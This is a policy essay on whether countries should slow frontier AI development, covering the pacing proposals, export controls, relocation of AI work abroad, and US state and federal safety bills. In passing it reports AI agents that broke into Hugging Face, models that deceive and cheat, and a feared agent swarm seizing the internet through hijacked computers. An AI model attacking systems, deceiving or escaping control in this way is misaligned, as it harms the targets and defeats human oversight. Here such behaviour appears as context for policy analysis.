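Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, makes an argument that would hold even if no other country followed. He criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than any oversight could, so a country should win first and regulate afterwards. Abiri says this belief is sound only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

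Abiri doubts that any lead lasts. In a ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. He attributes the smaller gap to cheaper training, open publication and researchers who change employers.

His figures are old, and David Sacks's estimate from June 2026 suggests that the gap has not vanished. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive. People who expect AI systems to start building their own successors think that even a few months could be decisive, so they disagree with him mostly about AI and only partly about regulation. Rapid diffusion also weakens the argument that the leader can reduce the danger at its source, because domestic rules then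 delay the danger for less time.

Abiri collects cases in which regulation was compatible with speed. The median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM reports that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%. Chinese companies face delays too: their chatbots were delayed in 2023, by roughly six months in Baidu's case. These cases make it plausible that a well-run testing duty would put little burden on developers. They don't support a capability limit, because its purpose is to slow developers down.

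Abiri then asks whether racing brings security, and he looks at three periods:

- Over about a year, the main threats are cyberattacks and fabricated media. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed share prices down. Labels that record a file's origin and liability for platforms would help, but both depend on law.
- Over one to three years, models could help far more people to make biological weapons. Governments would need to screen orders for synthetic DNA and check models before release.
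- Beyond that, a system that escapes human control might leave no chance to correct the mistake, and a race shortens the time for checking it beforehand.

Abiri's title describes a trap that countries fall into together. But if the trap is a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. To justify acting alone, Abiri needs the stronger claim that a country endangers itself by racing without safeguards even when its rival will not stop. His best support for this claim is that models leak, so a country that hurries to build dangerous systems may also be building them for enemies, who need only steal or download them. The summer's events also support the claim, since OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI as well as Hugging Face.

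Some domestic rules protect a country better than others, however. A laboratory that screens DNA orders can catch a dangerous one whichever country's model helped design it, but testing American models does not stop an attacker who downloads a Chinese one. Abiri himself reports that scholars expect unilateral approaches to be inadequate against risks that cross borders, and says he is not arguing for any particular kind of rule. His article makes a good case for keeping safeguards while a rival races, but not for a unilateral halt to training.

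## The case for slowing only as far as the lead allows

Between refusing all restraint and halting alone, a country can slow its own laboratories by no more than its lead over a rival that carries on. The best-known defence of this position is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by the head of Anthropic. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues similarly in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first.

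Pacing means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, without halting training. He wants this now because AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, and because the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

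His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has since begun.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
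3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The lead limits the second step. In a passage quoted at the start of Qian's critique, Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP [Chinese Communist Party]-associated projects will pull ahead". He therefore advises democracies to keep the lead "as large as possible".

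### Spending the lead

Under this rule, a halt can last only until Chinese laboratories catch up. An eight-month lead allows a halt of up to eight months if they keep their usual speed, and up to sixteen if they slow to half speed because they have less to learn from.

Amodei hopes for more time than the lead seems to allow. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. But in November he wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If China keeps its pace, even a one-year delay would use up the largest lead in that range. More time would require a Chinese slowdown or a wider lead, and he wants to pursue both.

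A country can use up its lead only once, so the timing of a slowdown matters. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Studying alignment on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can examine those faults directly.

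*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law based on five principles. Three are risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

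Each wait uses up part of the same lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there will be six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models between the take-off of recursive self-improvement and the capabilities he fears. On that assumption, 14-day waits add up to 84 days, which is within any current estimate of the lead. Waits of 90 days add up to about 18 months, which is longer than the lead Amodei thinks the United States has. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

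Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly little. He compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. After the first essay he thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 km/h, but after the second he revised that to 85.

His complaint points to a weakness in any limit based on the lead, which is that the size of the lead has no connection with how long it takes to make a model safe. If the safety work needs five years and the lead is eight months, the rule allows eight months. The position therefore makes sense only if a fairly short delay removes much of the danger. Amodei believes it does. He says the risks depend on how carefully people build AI and that good choices can make them very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz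 agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that care on the scale Anthropic has in mind will be enough for superintelligence.

### What Anthropic gains

Amodei's company would be subject to the law he proposes and might also benefit from it. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. The November sale raised $81.3 billion, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Part 2 came out eleven days after trading began.

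A lead-based limit suits a leading American company because it never requires the company to fall behind China, and because slowing every American laboratory equally tends to preserve their order. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, adds that when rules are suited to firms with large legal teams, incumbents get to write them and shut out newcomers. But the proposal would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws, and leave companies that complied liable for harm they caused, which counts against the view that it favors incumbents.

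Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. In October, Anthropic had already told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month. The announcement does not seem to have hurt the company, whose shares rose by about 7% that morning. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the announcement may not explain much of the rise.

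These facts do not refute the argument, but they are a reason to prefer outside checks to a company's word. For anyone who doubts Amodei's motives, embedded evaluators are therefore the most useful of his three steps, because they could confirm whether a delay happened and what the company did with the time.

### Conditions for slowing down

Many AI workers had asked for something more cautious in July. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that appeared a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to ..." automated AI development. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed it (Nolan, 2026), including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

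The letter asked for ways to coordinate in the future, as Mowshowitz describes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This makes it easier to support than Amodei's plan, but it leaves more undecided. A government could build every tool the signatories want and still have no rule for when to use them.

One possible rule is to slow down only if rivals agree to do the same. In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Tech Trenches called it a pledge the company would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. Such a condition protects the lead completely, but it lets any competitor block the slowdown.

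Among American companies, a law could remove that veto. On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. But Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. A statute that slowed all the laboratories would not require them to agree with each other. It would not bind rivals in China, so the lead would still limit how far American companies could slow.

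The other possible rule is to slow down when a model becomes dangerous, whatever rivals do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government set thresholds in advance for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a model passed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI more quickly. This would give up less of the lead than a halt, because only some of the research would slow. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing research outweigh the drawbacks, so they recommend preparing now and deciding later.

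Amodei's fifth principle is a stricter version. Regulators would block the training or release of models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap computing power. He would have an expert agency set the thresholds.

Danger thresholds and lead limits can conflict. If a model passes a threshold when the American lead is two months, and making it safe would take six, a threshold rule would stop the company for six months, but a lead rule would let it continue after two. A law that contains both rules has to specify which takes precedence. For the extreme case, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

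### How far ahead is far enough

Qian's objection applies here because if no one can say how large a lead would be enough, "get ahead first" can postpone restraint indefinitely. Several people in Washington told her that export controls and measures against distillation should come first, so that the United States would feel more comfortable with pacing.

She thinks the difficulty is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on broad measures of ability, yet many Americans still believe that China is winning. She traces this belief to six supposed Chinese advantages. Talent, electricity and data might let China catch up, while commercial success, the popularity of its open-weight models and the spread of AI through its economy might let it win without catching up. She argues that all six are either irrelevant to frontier progress or exaggerated.

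She expects any brain drain to be too small to change frontier progress during a slowdown. She cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much, and their shortage of computing power leaves researchers less room to try out ideas.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. More importantly, power is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory, and China is short of both. Slowing American laboratories would not give Chinese laboratories more chips.

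Chinese and American laboratories train their models on largely the same internet pages. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Progress also depends increasingly on post-training, the later stage that refines a model with specialised tasks and feedback. Qian cites an estimate that post-training used about 5% of the computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% in late 2026. Raw surveillance records help little with post-training, and Chinese laboratories still buy specialised data.

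Her argument about electricity and data is strong if the chip shortage lasts. Her argument about talent is weaker as a guide to a long slowdown. She says researchers stay in America for the computing power, the salaries and the chance to see frontier progress, and a strict limit could reduce at least their chance to see that progress. The 87 researchers also stayed while American laboratories were racing.

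Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the United States leads in, and for how long. He agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he doubts that a marginal advantage in frontier models becomes military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If he is right, losing a month or two of the lead does less harm than people fear. But the same facts can lead to the opposite conclusion, because Americans who believe that China is ahead in everything else may feel unable to give up any of their one advantage, which is the anxiety that Qian describes.

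Officials could calculate how large a lead a particular rule requires. A single 90-day wait would use up at most three months of the lead. If officials think their estimate of the lead could be wrong by three months, and want to keep three in reserve, they need a nine-month lead. The United States could start today if its lead is at the top of Amodei's range, but not if it is at the bottom. Fear could lead officials to inflate the reserve, so they would have to fix its size before the lead changed.

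The objection is weaker against Amodei than against the people Qian met, because he does not require a wider lead first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the American advantage is already large enough for reasonable precautions.

### Widening the lead

A government can widen its lead by holding its rival back or by moving faster itself, and Qian reports support for both. Moving faster raises the risk that pacing is meant to lower, especially if the added speed comes from recursive self-improvement.

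Sprinting first to widen the lead also gains less time than it seems to. Suppose Chinese laboratories, at their usual speed, will reach a dangerous capability in 20 months and American ones in 12. The Americans can wait up to eight months, until month 20, without falling behind. If they sprint and could reach the capability in month 8, they can wait twelve months, but the wait still ends at month 20. The sprint gives them longer to study nearly dangerous models but makes development more hurried. If Chinese laboratories learn from the faster American ones, they may reach the capability before month 20.

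The best reply to the objection is that holding the rival back extends the deadline, and Amodei's policies mostly fit this reply. He wants stricter chip controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres, and Anthropic has used part of its training delay to make its models harder to steal. These measures widen the lead without speeding up American development.

But they make the third step harder. A rival that sees another country deliberately widening the gap has less reason to believe that country wants a fair agreement. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that some Chinese commentators already read Amodei's plan as a way to contain China, and that the Global Times objected to its "regulatory monopolies". Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expected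 a rival to gain such an advantage might well speed up.

Fist and colleagues argue the opposite, that a longer lead gives the United States more leverage in negotiations as well as more time. That leverage depends on having something to offer. If the United States promised to relax its chip controls in return for verifiable restraint, China would gain by agreeing. Amodei wants to seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which leaves China only the benefit of shared safety. That may be enough if Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI as much as their standards committee does. If they don't, the United States would have to give up some of the lead that lets it slow down.

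## Which kinds of rule drive development abroad

A country that restricts its own laboratories gives up more of its lead if the restriction also sends work, customers or money to a rival. Some rules would do this a lot and others hardly at all, depending on how much the rule costs a developer, how hard the work is to move, and which companies the law covers.

### How development could leave

A company could move its headquarters, its training runs or its staff. It could also stay where it is and lose customers or investors to foreign rivals.

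Moving a headquarters is the easiest kind of relocation because it is mostly legal work, but it changes little. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls DeepMind the most influential British AI company, although Google bought it in 2014. The sale moved control to California, but the laboratory stayed in London, where British law still covers its work.

A company that moves its headquarters abroad can avoid only rules that apply to the company itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes one such rule, proposed by Representative Jayapal. AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether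 a firm that moved its headquarters to Toronto and kept its American customers would still need a charter.

A developer can move a training run abroad without moving its staff, because researchers in San Francisco can control computers in Abu Dhabi. Chinese developers already work this way, renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to address this loophole.

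Moving frontier AI training abroad is hard because a site needs huge numbers of advanced chips and may use as much electricity as a city. The US government also controls exports of those chips to many countries, so if it restricted frontier AI, it could block some of the ways around its own rules. But local restrictions on data centres could drive computing power out of a district, and perhaps out of the country, without making any model safer. American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in this year's elections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

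Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies cannot move all their researchers out of California within months. He is probably right, but over several years a company could open a foreign office, hire there and move only the people who train its models, leaving its sales staff behind.

Customers can leave fastest, because a business that reaches a model over the internet can switch to another by changing its software. If a rule affects only one American company, its customers will probably go to another American company, which is not leakage. They have a reason to go abroad only when the rule affects every leading American developer and a foreign model is nearly as good. Even then, some will refuse a Chinese model for security reasons.

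Investors can also move their money quickly, but they have few frontier laboratories to choose from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number at roughly five. An investor who sold shares in them would find few similar companies abroad outside China, and since January 2025 Treasury rules have barred Americans from some investments in Chinese AI. Much of the money would probably go into other industries, which would reduce development at home without increasing it abroad, adding to D but not to L.

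### Which companies the law covers

The fact that brings a company under a law, which lawyers call the legal hook, can matter as much as the burden the law imposes. Suppose an American law requires an outside review of every large training run on American soil. A company could avoid the review by training its model in Canada and still sell it to Americans. If the law instead covers every large model sold to Americans, moving the run to Canada would not help, and the company could avoid the review only by giving up its American customers.

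The second law also binds a Chinese company that wants to sell in the United States, so it does not put American companies at a disadvantage in their home market. American companies could still be at a disadvantage elsewhere. A rival that sells only in Brazil and Indonesia would avoid the cost of the review that an American company would pay for before selling the same model there.

Companies can realistically give up a small market. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned in December that some services might withdraw from American states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Countries face the same problem. Ritchie and colleagues write that Britain lacks both America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A British rule on sales would therefore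 give developers less reason to comply than an identical American one.

A rule on sales also misses systems that a laboratory keeps to itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that the operator offers to others, provided they earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the incident.

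A rule on activity inside the country covers unreleased models, but companies can avoid it by moving the activity abroad. One solution is to cover any company that sells in the country and apply the duties to everything it builds, including models it uses only internally. Another is to set size thresholds. Anthropic's draft federal bill builds on a framework that covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The research threshold would cover a laboratory that spent that much but sold nothing.

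Enforcement abroad would remain difficult under either solution. American inspectors would need permission to visit an office in Shanghai, for example. If a foreign developer gives away its model's weights, regulators have no sales to block.

### When every country writes its own rule

The choice of hook affects other governments too. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, looks at what happens when governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, while companies behave strategically and sometimes try to capture the rules. The article describes four outcomes:

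- **Arbitrage:** companies take advantage of differences between countries' rules, for instance by doing the restricted work where the rules are weakest.
- **Fragmentation:** each country insists on its own rules, so a company that operates in many countries faces many sets of requirements.
- **Clubs:** countries with similar interests agree on common rules, to avoid the first two outcomes.
- **Isolationism:** the interests differ too much and the stakes are too high for common rules, so countries turn inwards.

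Lancieri argues that governments and companies have to trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. These risks correspond quite closely to rules on training and rules on sales. If every country regulates only training within its borders, companies can train wherever the rules are weakest. If every country instead regulates all models sold there, companies cannot avoid the rules by moving, but one model might need separate approval in dozens of countries. A club of countries that accepted its members' tests would spare companies this repetition. Agreement between China and the United States would matter most, but they are the least likely to form such a club.

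Lancieri supports the argument with historical examples from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. These show that the pressures exist, but we can't use them to estimate how often each outcome will occur in frontier AI. The article's point about strategic companies also helps in judging threats to leave, because a company that wants a weaker rule has a reason to overstate how easily it could move, whether or not it intends to leave.

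### How the burden rises

Suppose a developer spends $50 billion a year and expects its next model to earn $60 billion in its first year. The table shows what different rules might cost it.

| Rule | Cost to the developer | Share of its yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to a regulator every year | $10 million | 0.02% |
| An outside audit every year | $50 million | 0.1% |
| A 30-day test before release | $4.9 billion in sales | 10% |
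| A licence that takes 90 days, with a 10% chance of refusal | $19.3 billion in expected sales | 39% |
| A ban on the next model | $60 billion in sales | 120% |

Reporting duties are a poor reason for a company to move abroad. As an invented example, if moving cost $5 billion and reporting cost $10 million a year, the company would need 500 years of saved reporting costs to recover the money. A ban on its next model is a stronger reason to leave, because it removes the revenue that the company's spending was meant to earn.

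Testing costs a company much more than an audit does because it delays sales. The table overstates this cost by assuming that the company loses every sale it would have made during the delay. If its competitors have to wait too, many customers will buy later instead. A uniform testing rule therefore costs each American company much less than the table suggests, unless foreign companies can sell comparable models in the meantime.

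American legislators have proposed rules at every level of strictness, and some bills combine several. The lightest is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to track recursive self-improvement, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. That would give companies almost no reason to move abroad.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three heavier bills that were before Congress or in draft in early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

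The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revision adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, so its everyday costs belong near the top of the table.

But its emergency power is a much heavier burden. In the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. A company deciding where to build would have to consider how likely such an order was. If it saw a 1% chance each year of losing the $60 billion model, its expected annual loss would be $600 million, 60 times the cost of the reports.

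Narrower government powers would give investors more certainty. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order (Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*). However, these limits could make the government too slow to stop a system that was already spreading.

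Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Because the licence is for release, a company that trained its model abroad would still need one to sell the model to Americans. The burden would depend on how long approval takes and how often the regulator refuses.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a requirement to test models before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to test them. An agency with too few testers could approve models after a superficial check, which would make D small. It could also keep safe models waiting, which would give companies a reason to release them abroad first. Because there are only about five laboratories to assess, the institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from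 scratch.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use, which would close the gap in the kill-switch bill. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

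The draft would also let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The burden would depend on the number CAISI chooses. A bound slightly above the current pace would not slow companies, while a bound at half that pace would be a real capability limit.

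Two further proposals start with a prohibition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Khanna's bill would also impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. These penalties might lead some staff to look for jobs abroad even if their company stayed.

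None of these proposals is law yet, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Nobody can yet observe how companies respond to the heavier rules, and the closest large body of evidence is about factories.

### What happened when environmental rules tightened

Economists have long tested the pollution haven hypothesis, the idea that factories move to countries with weak environmental rules. Many early studies found little or no effect. Later studies followed the same industries or companies as the rules on them changed, and found an effect, though usually a modest one.

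Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. In the 20 industries most affected by regulation, the costs accounted for more than half of the growth in trade.

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act Amendments led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. These companies did not favour developing countries, which suggests they weren't simply looking for the weakest rules.

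Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed this literature in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and concluded that countries that regulate first can lose some trade, jobs and plants in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses are small compared with general trends in trade and production.

This evidence suggests that reporting and audit rules would drive little development abroad. Pollution control has typically accounted for on the order of 1% of American manufacturers' costs, about 50 times the 0.02% share that reporting takes in the hypothetical. If costs of that size moved only a modest amount of production, reporting costs should move almost none.

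The factory studies are a much weaker guide to the effects of capability limits, because they mostly measured what happened when production became more expensive, while a capability limit stops a company from making its most valuable product. Averages are also less useful when an industry has few companies. A small average effect across thousands of factories is fairly dependable, but if one of five frontier laboratories moved abroad, a fifth of the industry would be gone.

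AI is also easier to sell across borders than the products of heavy industry. Cement is expensive to ship, which protects local producers from foreign competition, but a customer in Ohio can use a model running in Singapore almost as easily as one running in Virginia. Environmental studies may therefore underestimate how quickly AI customers would switch to foreign suppliers.

One finding does carry over to strict limits. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) attributes the small measured effects partly to the fact that the industries with the highest pollution costs also tend to be the hardest to move. A large burden may therefore cause little relocation if the work is tied to its location.

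### A strict limit with nowhere to go

A heavier rule gives companies a stronger reason to move, but it does not necessarily cause more leakage, because they also need a place where they can do the work.

Suppose that only ten sites in the world can train the next generation of models, and each can complete two runs a year. The seven American sites carry out 14 runs, and the three foreign sites carry out five of a possible six. Even if the United States banned these runs, which is the strictest kind of rule, only one could move abroad in the first year, so the leakage rate could not exceed 1/14, or about 7%.

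A much milder rule could cause more leakage if it covers work that is easy to move. If the United States required a licence to adapt small models, which takes few chips, a developer could rent computers in another country the same day. Leakage is likely to be worst where a rule is expensive to follow and the work is easy to move. This favours limits on the largest runs, or on the computing power that companies give to automated research, which California's governor has proposed letting the state cap. Better algorithms could still offset part of these limits' effect at home, as with a ban on data centres.

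The number of sites would grow beyond ten. If the ban led investors to build three more abroad, those sites could host another six runs a year, and the leakage rate could rise to 7/14, or 50%. Leakage under a strict limit may therefore be low at first and much higher after a few years, depending on how quickly other countries can get chips and electricity.

The restricted companies' customers could leave sooner, because foreign laboratories that already have models can sell to them without building a training site. But serving new customers also takes chips. A laboratory short of chips would have to divide its supply between serving customers and training its next model, so a sudden increase in business could slow its development even as revenue rose.

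The time between passing a law and enforcing it matters for the same reason. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues object that 18 months is a very long time at the current pace of AI. The delay would also give companies time to find computing power abroad before the limits applied to them. A limit on the largest runs would drive less development abroad if it took effect quickly, or if the law covered the foreign runs of any company that sells to Americans.

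## Relocation threats and the fight over US state laws

Escaping a state law looks much easier than escaping a national one, which requires a company to move work abroad and find chips there. A laboratory that moved from San Francisco to Austin would keep its suppliers, its currency and probably most of its staff, who would need no visas. If restrictions on frontier AI drive developers away, the effect should therefore appear first among the US states, especially in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

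The states are an imperfect test of whether national restrictions would drive AI companies abroad. Their frontier laws apply to developers based on model size and revenue, so a company that moved to Austin and kept selling to Californians would probably still have to comply. A company would therefore gain less by moving to another state than by moving abroad, though the move would also cost less.

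### How each bill borrowed from the last

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the strictest of the state bills that CSIS compared. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing power to train. Besides the shutdown requirement, it would have placed duties on auditors and required operators of computing clusters to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

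OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so leaving would not exempt them. He added that technology companies had made the same prediction about California's privacy law, and that it had not come true. Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

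Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and emphasised transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law that September. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing clusters. It covered only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators had added compulsory outside evaluation in July but removed it before the final version.

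New York's RAISE Act was softened in a similar way. An early version would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models and required them to hire outside evaluators. Industry fiercely opposed the evaluations, and legislators removed both provisions before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. The final version uses SB 53's thresholds.

Illinois's SB 315 started from the same list of duties and restored the outside audit that California and New York had dropped. It also puts duties on the auditors, who can face penalties.

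| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Approved in 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audit | Compulsory | Optional | Optional | Compulsory from January 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Not required | Not required | Not required |

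The three enacted laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives in immediate danger.

Other proposals concern who should do the checking. Two California bills, as first written in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers (SB 813) and required AI auditors to enrol with the state (AB 1405). Virginia and Connecticut have since enacted laws that rely on independent verification organisations. In Massachusetts, a Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and Anthropic disagrees with other big technology firms about it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

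This history partly supports the claim that a working rule spreads by example. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", since other states moved quickly towards it once it had settled into its mild form. But CSIS also points out that the same companies, experts and campaign groups took part in each debate, so the laws might have ended up alike even if no state had copied another. The version that spread was also the lightest. California's example may have helped persuade New York to regulate frontier AI, and may also have helped persuade it to adopt a weaker law than it otherwise would have.

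### Threats, departures and their causes

As far as news reports show, no frontier developer has moved out of a state because of its AI law. OpenAI was still based in San Francisco when California sued it on 16 November 2026, and so was Anthropic when its shares began trading three days later. Investors have not abandoned California either. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to those two companies, according to an August count in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Investment might have been even higher without SB 53, the state's AI law.

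Other companies have left California for other reasons. Chevron moved to Houston in 2024, Realtor.com moved to Texas the next year, and Public Storage announced this year that it would move to a Dallas suburb. The Los Angeles Times' *As companies move out of state, is California's $4.25 trillion economy* (2026) reports that 533 more companies left the state than entered it in 2023. Businesses complain of high taxes, expensive housing, energy and construction, and complex regulations in many industries. Some very rich residents have also left over a proposed tax on billionaires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire exodus?* (2026). If a frontier laboratory moved to Texas, the move alone would not show that an AI law had driven it out, because its owners might well be avoiding one of these costs.

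Withheld models and staff cuts are harder to trace to a law, because a company does not have to explain why it never released a product or filled a job. The best-known cases of withheld models in 2026 had other causes. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April because it was good at finding security flaws, and withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of a federal order.

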